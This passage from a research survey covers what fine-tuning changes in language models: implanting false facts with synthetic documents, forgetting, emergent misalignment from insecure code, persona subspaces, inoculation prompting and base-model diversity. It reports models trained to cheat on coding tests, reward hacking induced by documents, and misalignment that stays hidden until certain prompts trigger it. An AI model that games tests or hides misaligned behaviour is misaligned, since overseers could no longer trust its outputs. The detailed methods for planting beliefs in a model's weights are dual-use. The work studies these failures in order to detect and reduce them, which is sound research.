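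Huang and colleagues present this as a possible addition to elasticity, and some of their results fit both theories. For example, models trained to misbehave returned to normal quickly after benign training. Unlike Ji and colleagues, they found a rapid rebound however long the first stage had lasted. They could not measure the two forces directly in models of this size, so their experiments test the theory's general predictions but not its equations.

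*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that seems to favour elasticity. The researchers ranked 15,000 ordinary instruction examples by the size of the gradient each produced, then fine-tuned two post-trained models on 3,000 examples taken from the top of the ranking, from the middle, or at random. The table shows the KL divergence of each fine-tuned model from its original base and post-trained versions, where lower means a closer match.

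| Model | Training examples | Distance from base model | Distance from post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Middle gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Middle gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Training on the examples with the largest gradients left both models closest to their base versions. Bach and colleagues also found that these examples were mostly short answers to classification and factual questions. They averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 55 in the middle group and 202 in the group with the smallest gradients. Chat models tend to write long replies, so short answers are unlikely outputs for them. Training on short answers may have removed the chat style, and that alone could explain why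 the models resembled their base versions.

The gradients give only modest support for elasticity. In parts of the final layer, larger gradients pointed more towards the base model's weights, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41. The middle layers showed no such relationship.

The experiments show that later training can quickly undo fine-tuning, but not that the relative size of the datasets is the cause. The earlier behaviour also seems to remain available inside the model. *Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) found that fine-tuned models can still process their predecessors' internal representations and then behave like those predecessors, which suggests that fine-tuning adds to the earlier computation more than it replaces it.

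### Implanting a false fact with invented documents

Fine-tuning can also override facts a model has learned. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B to treat 450°F as the standard temperature for baking a cake, instead of the usual 350°F. Their method, synthetic document fine-tuning, imitates the way a model learns facts in pretraining.

The researchers first write several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, with background, reasons and consequences. A language model lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, and ideas for each type. It then writes, criticises and revises the documents. The main experiments used 40,000 documents per fact, each about 500 tokens long, which cost about $80 to generate.

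The team then trained the model on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without the web pages, the model tended to bring up the implanted fact in unrelated answers. After training on a false story about a drug's approval, for example, it might mention the drug when someone asked for help with a novel. Starting each invented document with a fixed tag reduced these unrelated mentions further. The loss excluded the tag, so the model learned to associate the subject with the tag but not to write the tag.

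Belief in a fact typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. With the total held at 40,000, more varied documents made little difference to answers to direct questions but greatly improved answers to questions about the fact's consequences. Consistent documents that clearly stated the claim worked better than vague ones, while the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in them had no clear effect.

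The change to the weights can be very small. The team trained a low-rank adapter, which leaves the original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to them. Even a rank-one adapter, the smallest possible, implanted facts well after ten passes through the documents.

Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, found that training on documents that discuss whether a model exploits flaws in its scoring can make it do so more or less often, even if the documents don't demonstrate the behaviour.

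### How deep the belief goes

A model might repeat "450°F" without using the figure anywhere else. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured belief by behaviour and internal representations, without assuming that the model believes things as a person does. They tested 24 false facts in several ways.

To answer indirect questions, the model had to use the false fact without a reminder. The tasks were to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. Trained models usually gave answers consistent with the false fact, except when the fact was among the most implausible. The training probably has less influence on topics further from the fact's subject. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes this pattern in models trained on political views, although the training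 still affected their behaviour on a separate task.

The researchers also told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. They asked it to find errors in a text containing the false claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. For most claims, the trained model kept the false belief and often defended it with details from the invented documents.

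Reasoning for longer made little difference. The team implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B and varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. In one trace, the model noted that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F. The model rarely changed an answer it had reached early in the trace.

Finally, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements generally labelled the implanted claims true and the real facts false. For a stricter test, the team trained new probes on a mixture of implanted and genuine facts in a smaller Llama model. The table shows the four kinds of false fact and the result of this test.

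| Kind of false fact | Example | Could the stricter probes detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | No |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
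| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

Detection does not prove disbelief, because the invented documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected traces of this. The events in the first row also contradicted nothing in the training data, so they provide little evidence about overriding a prior.

All the challenges were in the prompt and left the weights unchanged. A model that keeps its fine-tuned belief about cakes under these challenges might still lose it after further training on ordinary recipes.

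### Prompts, direct edits and implausible facts

Slocum and colleagues compared this method with a system prompt asserting the false fact, using the most effective of 20 versions written by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The prompted models did well on indirect questions but often abandoned the claim when challenged. This is partly what a model that follows instructions should do, since the challenge contradicted the earlier prompt. The fine-tuned model had no such prompt to disregard.

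They also tried AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights directly. It treats a matrix in the network as a store of keys and values. The key is the model's internal representation of a subject, such as baking a cake, and the value is the associated fact. The method calculates a change to the matrix that links the key to a new value and is meant to leave other facts unchanged.

AlphaEdit performed poorly on nearly every test. It is designed for short associations, so the team had to divide each story into many claims. A short claim such as "the amendment passed by 52% to 48%" does not identify the amendment. But adding the missing details changes the representation that serves as the key, so the edit may attach the new value to the wrong thing. Rewriting each claim in more ways did not consistently help. The results show AlphaEdit is unsuited to complex stories, but it may still work for a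 single fact such as a capital city.

Fine-tuning worked least well on obviously false claims. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The prior probability of the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in success between facts on most tests. The model's own rating of a claim's plausibility predicted success less well.

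The amount of opposing evidence probably explains much of this. Pretraining data contains many texts about gravity, and the inverse square law also underlies the material on orbits and tides. A golfer's career decision is connected to little else in the data. If this explanation is right, resistance depends on how much pretraining text bears on the fact, whereas in the elasticity theory it depends on the size of the whole dataset. Across three model families with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, fine-tuning implanted facts in larger models at least as easily as in smaller ones.

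### Forgetting, and how to reduce it

Fine-tuning can damage knowledge and skills that have nothing to do with the new examples. Diao and colleagues trained three models on 19,000 correct solutions to maths problems, then tested them on maths and on general knowledge, instruction following and Chinese pronouns. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with a method that gives less weight to tokens where the model is confident:

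weight = entropy of the 20 most likely tokens / ln 20

The weight is close to 0 when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one token and 1 when all 20 tokens are equally likely. The table gives average scores, rounded to whole numbers.

| Model | Maths: before, ordinary, weighted | General tests: before, ordinary, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68, 69, 69 | 81, 77, 80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 44, 67, 66 | 85, 82, 84 |
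| GLM4-9B | 35, 40, 39 | 77, 71, 73 |

The weighting preserved nearly all the improvement in maths and prevented about a third to three-quarters of the decline in general performance. Losses on individual tests can be larger than the average. Most of Qwen3-4B's decline came from the Chinese pronoun test, where ordinary fine-tuning lowered its score from 85.2 to 74.5.

Another common remedy penalises the model for moving away from its original probabilities. It reduced forgetting in Qwen3-4B, but in Qwen2.5-32B it produced a maths score 13 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning did and preserved general skill no better. Staying close to the original model is therefore not enough if the penalty also blocks useful changes.

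Bach and colleagues reduced forgetting by training only on examples with medium-sized gradients. They trained models on four tasks in turn and measured how far performance on earlier tasks fell from its peak. In Qwen3-4B, the drop was 18.5 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 4.3 with their selection method. Forgetting was already low in two other models, and selection did not reduce it. Calculating the gradients added 51% to the computation.

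Both methods make it harder to override a strong prior because they discount the examples that contradict it most. In the dash example, the entropy of 0.10 gives the comma a weight of only 0.03, so the model would learn very little from the commas that the developer wants it to learn. Training on maths solutions can teach a useful skill without these conflicts, but teaching a dash-free style depends on them. The developer could give punctuation its full weight and reduce the weight of other confident conflicts, although Diao and colleagues did not test such an exception.

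## What else changes when a model is fine-tuned on resisted outputs

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad outputs can make it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, if a quiz company fine-tunes a model to give confident wrong answers to trivia questions, the model may also start lying or giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training data is benign. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) treats this effect as related to emergent misalignment but distinct from it.

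### Insecure code, with and without a reason

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The users in these examples had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the misalignment rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 that the team had fixed in advance.

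The most informative control kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this version behaved normally on the test questions, as did models trained on secure code. The broad change therefore depended on both the insecure code and the circumstances in which the assistant wrote it.

The teaching version still caused some misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with GPT-4.1 and found almost no misalignment on the ordinary questions. When the questions were reworded to look like requests for class materials, the rate rose to 7.1%. The rate stayed near zero in models trained on secure code, and GPT-4o trained on the teaching version reached only 0.3%.

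Even harmless training data can cause broad misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became broadly misaligned, while a version trained on popular tastes did not. A developer who only wants an eccentric character could therefore end up with a misaligned model.

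### Why a narrow lesson spreads

One explanation is that the model already contains a harmful persona, a pattern of behaviour that applies across many subjects. Fine-tuning would then strengthen this persona instead of teaching each kind of harmful behaviour separately.

Another explanation is the intent the data implies. Someone who supplies insecure code without a warning is probably careless or malicious, but a teacher's request gives an innocent reason for supplying the same code. If training makes the model more like the kind of person who would write the examples, the two datasets should have different effects. Tan and colleagues suggest that training on odd tastes works similarly, because the model associates those tastes with malice.

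A third explanation is that a general change is easier to learn than a narrow one. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) credits Soligo and colleagues with showing this, and *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an argument that the broad solution is more stable and reaches a lower loss. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) searched for exceptions by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong case in which a model fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. This supports the explanation, although other training methods might still produce such a model.

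The three explanations are compatible. The implied intent could determine which persona training strengthens, and the ease of a general change could explain why the persona appears outside the training subject. The persona explanation makes the distinct prediction that the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this. They could use a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

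Pretraining can influence the character a model adopts as an assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and asked them to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in various scenarios. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up roughly 1% of the training data, cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Adding documents about badly behaved systems instead raised the rate from 45% to 51%.

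Some of this influence survived post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest conduct, the model trained on text about well-behaved systems chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model trained on more text about badly behaved systems also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one, so bad tendencies learned earlier do not simply persist through post-training.

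### Removing and adding a persona

Nadaf tested the persona explanation directly in July 2026, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model read the same answers twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four subjects, including code, and kept the four main directions for each, which together define a subspace. The subspaces for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.51, where identical subspaces would score 1 and random ones below 0.001.

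Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the persona subspace from its activations. Unlike steering, which adds a chosen amount along a direction, removal subtracts whatever amount is already there, so values of 3 and −2 along the direction both become 0.

| Condition | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the persona subspace removed | 0.0% |
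| Fine-tuning with a random subspace of the same size removed | 27.5% |
| Original model with the persona added at five increasing strengths | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% |

Adding a random direction of the same strength to the original model produced no misalignment. Together, the two interventions are good evidence that the subspace plays a causal role and existed before fine-tuning. But removing the subspace from a model that had already become misaligned eliminated only about a third of the bad answers, and preventing the weights from changing along the same directions during training had no effect.

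The removal also eliminated the narrow bad behaviour that the training was meant to teach, which fell from 90% of answers to zero. Nadaf could not tell whether the intervention had removed misalignment in particular or the ability to portray any bad character. A novelist who wants a cunning villain would need a model that keeps this ability.

The experiment gives less clear evidence that intent matters. At the first training step, insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the same code with a teaching request did, but ordinary chat data pushed it further than either. After training, the version trained with the teaching request gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, and the version trained without it did so 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, which reverses the original result. All the measurements come from one model, and Nadaf extracted the subspace after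 post-training, so the subspace's origin is unknown.

### The case against a general persona

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (August 2026), Li, Dai and colleagues argued that the effect is ordinary generalisation from the training data. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code or bad advice, in 12 combinations, and tested them on 822 prompts. For each prompt, they measured the distance between its activations in the original model and the average activations for the training prompts. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the worse the fine-tuned model behaved, with an average correlation of −0.73. The original models showed almost no such pattern.

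The format of the training data also affected misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content the same. For example, an answer expressing a taste for recorder solos became a function that returned the same sentence. The code versions caused about half as much misalignment on average. The test questions resemble requests for advice, which fits the idea that the effect spreads most to prompts similar to those in training.

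Their third argument is that different datasets do not produce one shared direction of misalignment. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions learned from bad medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, but the similarity between the medical advice and insecure code directions was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised the medical model's rate to 15.3%.

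Finally, Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models that had only been prompted to be evil. If fine-tuning simply switched on an evil persona, the two should behave alike. In the fine-tuned models, misbehaviour declined with distance from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75 across four models. When the models were only prompted, the average was −0.08, but they varied widely, and one had a correlation of −0.66.

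These results are evidence against the idea that fine-tuning replaces one character with another everywhere, but weaker evidence against a persona that appears mainly in certain contexts. Distance also cannot explain why the model changes for the worse. The secure and insecure datasets contain the same requests, so a test prompt is equally far from both, yet only the insecure answers cause misalignment. The main correlation uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the layer that gave the best result, so distance would predict behaviour on a single prompt less accurately.

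The finding about directions limits what Nadaf's experiment can establish. The three fine-tuned models changed in nearly the same direction, but all three were trained on bad advice, the kind of data for which Li and colleagues also found high similarity. Nadaf's shared subspace included code before fine-tuning, but that does not show that training on code affects it in the same way as training on advice.

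Some apparent features of emergent misalignment may also come from accidental differences in the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover after only a few good examples. Much of this rapid recovery came from differences in answer length. After correcting for length, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

### Misalignment or lost ability?

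A model that gives false medical advice may be behaving deceptively, or it may have lost some medical knowledge. In November 2026, Domingues and colleagues addressed this problem with EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight kinds of bad behaviour separately from ability. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items, excluding items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained models on good answers to the same prompts.

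They measured the increase in each behaviour as a fraction of the room available for an increase:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a behaviour appeared in 20% of answers before training and 60% afterwards, the shift would be 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. The table shows each model's average shift and its change on three tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following.

| Model | Average shift towards misalignment | Change in ability (percentage points) | Change in coherent answers (percentage points) |
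|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Loss of capability cannot explain most of the misalignment. Three models that clearly shifted toward misalignment became slightly more capable, and the models trained on good answers barely shifted. Some of Ministral's very high misalignment score may reflect its loss of capability. The fall in coherence is a separate problem because the benchmark excludes incoherent answers, and the remaining answers may not be typical.

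Qwen3.8-27B barely changed. Domingues and colleagues suggest that its unusual architecture limited the training, since their adapters could change the attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. The result is therefore weak evidence that newer models resist emergent misalignment. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one training run.

A developer who checks a fine-tuned model with a few general questions could overlook changes in particular behaviours. On average across the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, but it shifted discriminatory behaviour by 0.18.

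### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

The teaching version of the insecure code suggests a way to limit these side effects. If the request gives a reason for a bad answer, training on that answer is less likely to change the model's general character. In inoculation prompting, the developer therefore adds an instruction to the training prompts that openly asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes it after training.

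Tan and colleagues demonstrated the method by training GPT-4.1 on correct maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it both habits. When they used a system prompt during training to tell the model that it always speaks Spanish, it answered other questions in English after training but still often used capitals. In three experiments on emergent misalignment, including the one on unusual tastes, a training prompt describing the assistant as malicious greatly reduced broad misalignment, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

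Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method in four settings where the training data taught a useful skill along with a bad habit. Their paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, is a separate one with the same main title.

| Skill | Bad habit in the data | Instruction added during training | Result without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | Solutions that pass only the test shown | Pass only that test | More correct solutions and less cheating than ordinary fine-tuning |
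| Rating restaurant reviews | Higher scores for any review that mentions ambiance | Give those reviews higher scores | Best wording recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Finding greatest common divisors | Always agreeing with the user, who was always right in training | Treat the user's answer as correct | Most such wordings reduced false agreement, usually with a small loss of skill |
| Writing persuasive replies | Rudeness | Write a mean reply | Four of five wordings reduced rudeness, and persuasiveness rose slightly |

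In the coding test, models trained with two of the four inoculation prompts solved more problems than the original model, even though every training example contained a cheating solution. The models could still learn Python syntax and how to follow instructions from these examples. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on another programming language, were much less effective. Adding a warning only after training was also less effective than inoculation.

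### Surprise in both directions

Inoculation seems to work by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising. If the prompt has already made Spanish likely, Spanish answers create little pressure to change the weights. Wichers and colleagues express the idea with a simple formula for any trait that someone can score:

change without the instruction = *k* · (score of the training data − original model's score with the instruction)

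The constant *k* measures how well the model's training carries over to prompts without the instruction. In a small test on traits such as playfulness and brevity, *k* was usually close to 1.

Suppose a company scores answers for brevity from 0 to 100. The original model scores 10, the training answers score 80, and *k* is 1. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the model's score by 70 points, to 80. If an instruction to be brief already raises the original model's score to 70, training with that instruction adds only 10 points, so the fine-tuned model scores 20 without the instruction. If the instruction raises the original model's score to 90, training with it should make the model less brief.

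Window shifting uses the same reasoning to strengthen the effect of training. The company would train the model on brief answers to prompts that ask for long ones. If asking for long answers lowers the original model's brevity score from 10 to 0, the training data, at 80, is 80 points away instead of 70, so the fine-tuned model should give briefer answers to every prompt. Trials with answer length have found this effect, but the models also became worse at following instructions about length. Window shifting had no consistent advantage over ordinary fine-tuning for producing the shortest possible answers.

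For the writer who wants no em dashes, banning dashes in the training prompts could therefore weaken the training, because the model would learn mainly to avoid them when told to. The dashes could return when the instruction is absent.

Nadaf cites a result from Drake and Eberstadt that fits the same reasoning. When they steered a model away from a harmful persona during fine-tuning, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. The steering may have forced training to push harder in the opposite direction to fit the data. They used one 7-billion-parameter model and one training run per condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

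The formula is only an approximation. How strongly a prompt produced the bad habit correlated with how well it prevented learning at between 0.57 and 0.69 in three of the four settings, and at 0.90 in the restaurant reviews. Small changes in wording could also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced false agreement much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

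Related traits are hard to separate with inoculation. When Wichers and colleagues trained a model to be playful and brief, inoculation against brevity removed nearly all of it and kept most of the playfulness. When they trained a model to be empathetic and playful, inoculation against playfulness also blocked the empathy, probably because playful answers tend to be warm.

### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

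Inoculation requires the developer to know the unwanted behaviour in advance. Wichers and colleagues also found signs that longer training weakens the protection. Inoculation made two of the six models they tested more likely to obey requests for the unwanted behaviour after training. Their experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

Other prompts can also trigger the behaviour after training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt describing the assistant as malicious. The finished model behaved well without a system prompt, but some harmless system prompts, such as one asking it to seek the truth, brought the misalignment back. The same prompts did not cause misalignment in the original model.

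Adding good examples can hide misalignment in a similar way. When the training data was 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 22.3% with a system prompt containing instructions to format answers as Python text. Training on 10,000 ordinary chat examples after the insecure code worked better, leaving a rate of 0.41% even with the Python prompt. These results support Li and colleagues' argument that similarity to the training data matters. They are also a reason to test a fine-tuned model with prompts that resemble its training examples.

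Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong trivia answers, using an instruction that asked for wrong trivia answers and honesty on everything else. When GPT-4.1 had written the wrong answers itself, the finished model showed no misalignment under similar or opposite instructions. But with the exact training instruction, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Generating the examples with the model being trained therefore reduces the risk, but the quiz company would still face it, because its finished product would probably use the same instruction as in training.

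## Using a base model or mixing one in

Fine-tuning a finished model to remove a tendency often has side effects. A developer can instead go back to the base model, which may never have had the tendency. Base models are less predictable than their post-trained versions, but they write worse and follow instructions less reliably. To get some of the benefits of both, a developer can alternate between the two models within a sentence.

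### Which tendencies a base model lacks

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many writers, and post-training then teaches it to write as one assistant. Tendencies that come from post-training should therefore be weak or absent in the base model. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested whether hints in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, change a model's answer. In four of five model families, hints changed the base model's answer only 0.2% to 4% as often as they changed the post-trained version's. The exception was Qwen2.5, possibly because earlier instruction-tuned Qwen models generated some of its pretraining data.

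Using a base model doesn't remove tendencies learned in pretraining. A base model has seen the usual ending of a proverb and the ordinary value of π just as often as its post-trained version has, so switching to it is unlikely to help override either. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), researchers swapped instruction datasets between pretrained models and found that the models' cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement, depended more on their pretraining than on their instruction data.

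Both kinds of tendency can affect the same request. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the exact probability of each answer when models choose a random number from 1 to *N*. Base models chose the lowest and highest numbers 30% to 60% as often as an average number in between, and post-trained models almost never chose them. Base models chose multiples of ten about as often as chance predicts, while post-trained models mostly avoided them. Switching to a base model would therefore remove the bias against multiples of ten but only reduce the bias against the lowest and highest numbers.

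Post-training may strengthen one of many tendencies the base model already has. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, gave two model families 15 random-choice tasks and began the answers in 100 ways, from "Yeet! The number is literally" to "According to my calculations, the number is". The base models' choices varied greatly with the opening. After supervised fine-tuning, nearly all openings led to the same distribution, which closely matched one the base model had already produced. The researchers chose this match from 100 candidates after seeing the result, which made a close match easier to find. Ansari, who used only one prompt for the base models, could not predict from a base model which number its post-trained version would choose most often.

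### Random numbers and games

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares Llama-3.1 base models of 8 and 70 billion parameters with four post-trained versions of each. These are Meta's Llama-Instruct and three versions of Tulu 3, one trained with supervised examples (SFT), one with preference pairs (DPO) and one with the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning.

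They first collected 1,500 random numbers between 0 and 10 from each model. The post-trained models strongly favoured 7. The base models also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin. West and Potts measured unevenness with the chi-squared statistic:

χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

The post-trained models' values were at least about ten times the base models'. Raising the temperature of the 8-billion-parameter post-trained models did not make their choices as even as the base model's, because much of the added randomness produced invalid answers.

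When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, some of the larger post-trained models used the numbers more evenly than the base model did, but only by avoiding repeats. Ten random draws from 11 numbers contain about three repeats on average, and a sequence with none should appear only about once in 650 attempts. Every post-trained model most often produced sequences with no repeats, while the base models most often produced sequences with three.

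Predictable players are easier to beat at games such as rock-paper-scissors. West and Potts had each model play 500 games of ten rounds against a program that had access to the model's probabilities and played the best reply to the model's most likely move. In hide-and-seek, the program searched the model's most likely hiding place. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. A perfectly random player would score 0 in rock-paper-scissors and 71.4 in hide-and-seek.

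| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu-SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu-DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu-Full | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base models did best in every column, but they still lost more rounds of rock-paper-scissors than they won. An ordinary opponent, who cannot see the models' probabilities, would exploit any of them less. The post-trained models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, a pattern the base models did not consistently show.

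Among these models, those that scored higher on a popular set of benchmarks tended to do worse on the random tasks. West and Potts suggest that there may be a fundamental trade-off between the two. However, the comparison covers only ten models, all from one family, and post-training is designed to improve the skills that benchmarks measure. The correlation may therefore mostly reflect the difference between base and post-trained models.

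Newer models show the same loss of randomness. In all 15 pairs of models that Ansari compared, the post-trained version spread probability less evenly across the numbers than the base version did. When choosing from 1 to 30, the base version of Gemma-3-4B gave 17 a probability of 3.1%, close to the 3.3% expected by chance, while the post-trained version gave it 99.96%. None of these models had more than 8 billion parameters. The simplest way to get a random number is to generate it with ordinary software and give it to the model, as Ansari recommends.

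### Poems and stories

Creative writing is a better reason to use a base model, because ordinary software cannot produce an original image or plot. West and Potts asked three of the 70-billion-parameter models for four-line poems on everyday subjects. For each of four subjects, people compared 15 poems in pairs and judged originality, pleasantness or overall preference. A base-model poem ranked first for originality on all four subjects, for preference on one and for pleasantness on none. Preference correlated more with pleasantness (0.34) than with originality (−0.08), so training on people's preferences could make poems more pleasant without making them more original.

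The contests rewarded the best poem from each group, not the typical one. The base model's poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15. A poet looking for one striking line might accept that, but someone who needs a usable poem on the first attempt probably would not.

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss of variety in longer fiction. They had four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue published stories. Human writers alternate between staying on a subject and changing it abruptly. In continuations of *New Yorker* stories, this rhythm was 8% less varied in the base model's writing than in the human writers', and 22% less varied in the fully trained model's. Post-training also reduced conflict and surprise and made the prose style more uniform. The base model received only the story, while the others also received an instruction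 in chat format, so part of the change from the base model to the first post-trained version may come from the prompt.

### What a base model loses

More variety often comes with lower quality. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, measuring diversity as the average difference in meaning between 16 answers to the same prompt. The two fully post-trained versions kept 38% and 34% of the base model's diversity, but more than 97% of the time a language model judged their stories better than the base model's.

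Some of the base model's variety was error. On school arithmetic, it was right in 56% of single attempts, compared with 93% for the post-trained reasoning model. Given 16 attempts at each problem, both models found the right answer at least once for 94% to 97% of the problems, so they differed mainly in reliability.

The loss of diversity also depended on the training method and data. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces from two other models removed 62% of the base model's diversity. Versions trained only with reinforcement learning kept 93% of that diversity on average, but their stories were no better than the base model's. Telling the reasoning model to skip its reasoning did not restore the lost diversity.

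A base model also needs more help to understand a request, which examples can provide by giving it a pattern to continue. Ansari showed base models two example questions with answers before asking for a random number. The base version of OLMo-2-7B then replied with a valid number and nothing else 99.5% of the time, but Gemma-3-1B did so 34% of the time and Mistral-7B less than 3%. West and Potts discarded invalid answers and kept generating poems until they had enough of the right length, so their comparisons leave out these failures.

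### Choosing a model for each word

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, tried to combine a base model's variety with a post-trained model's quality. In their method, BACo, both models read the same text, and a simple program called a router decides which of them supplies the next token:

*P*(token) = *w* · *P*(token from base model) + (1 − *w*) · *P*(token from post-trained model)

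The router sets *w* to 1 for the base model and 0 for the post-trained one. Prior-aware decoding also combines two sets of probabilities, but it gets both from one model by using two prompts.

The best router used two rules. If the post-trained model's most likely token is punctuation or formatting, that model writes it. Otherwise, the base model writes the next token if it gives every token a probability below a threshold *γ*, and the post-trained model writes it if not. When the base model gives no token a high probability, that suggests many continuations are reasonable, so variety should do little harm. Raising *γ* makes the base model write more of the text.

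Suppose a novelist asks for a story about an innkeeper and sets *γ* to 0.3. The probabilities below are invented.

| Text so far | Base model's likeliest next word | Post-trained model's likeliest next word | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The innkeeper | was (0.15) | smiled (0.80) | Base model writes "kept" |
| The innkeeper kept | a (0.40) | a (0.70) | Post-trained model writes "a" |
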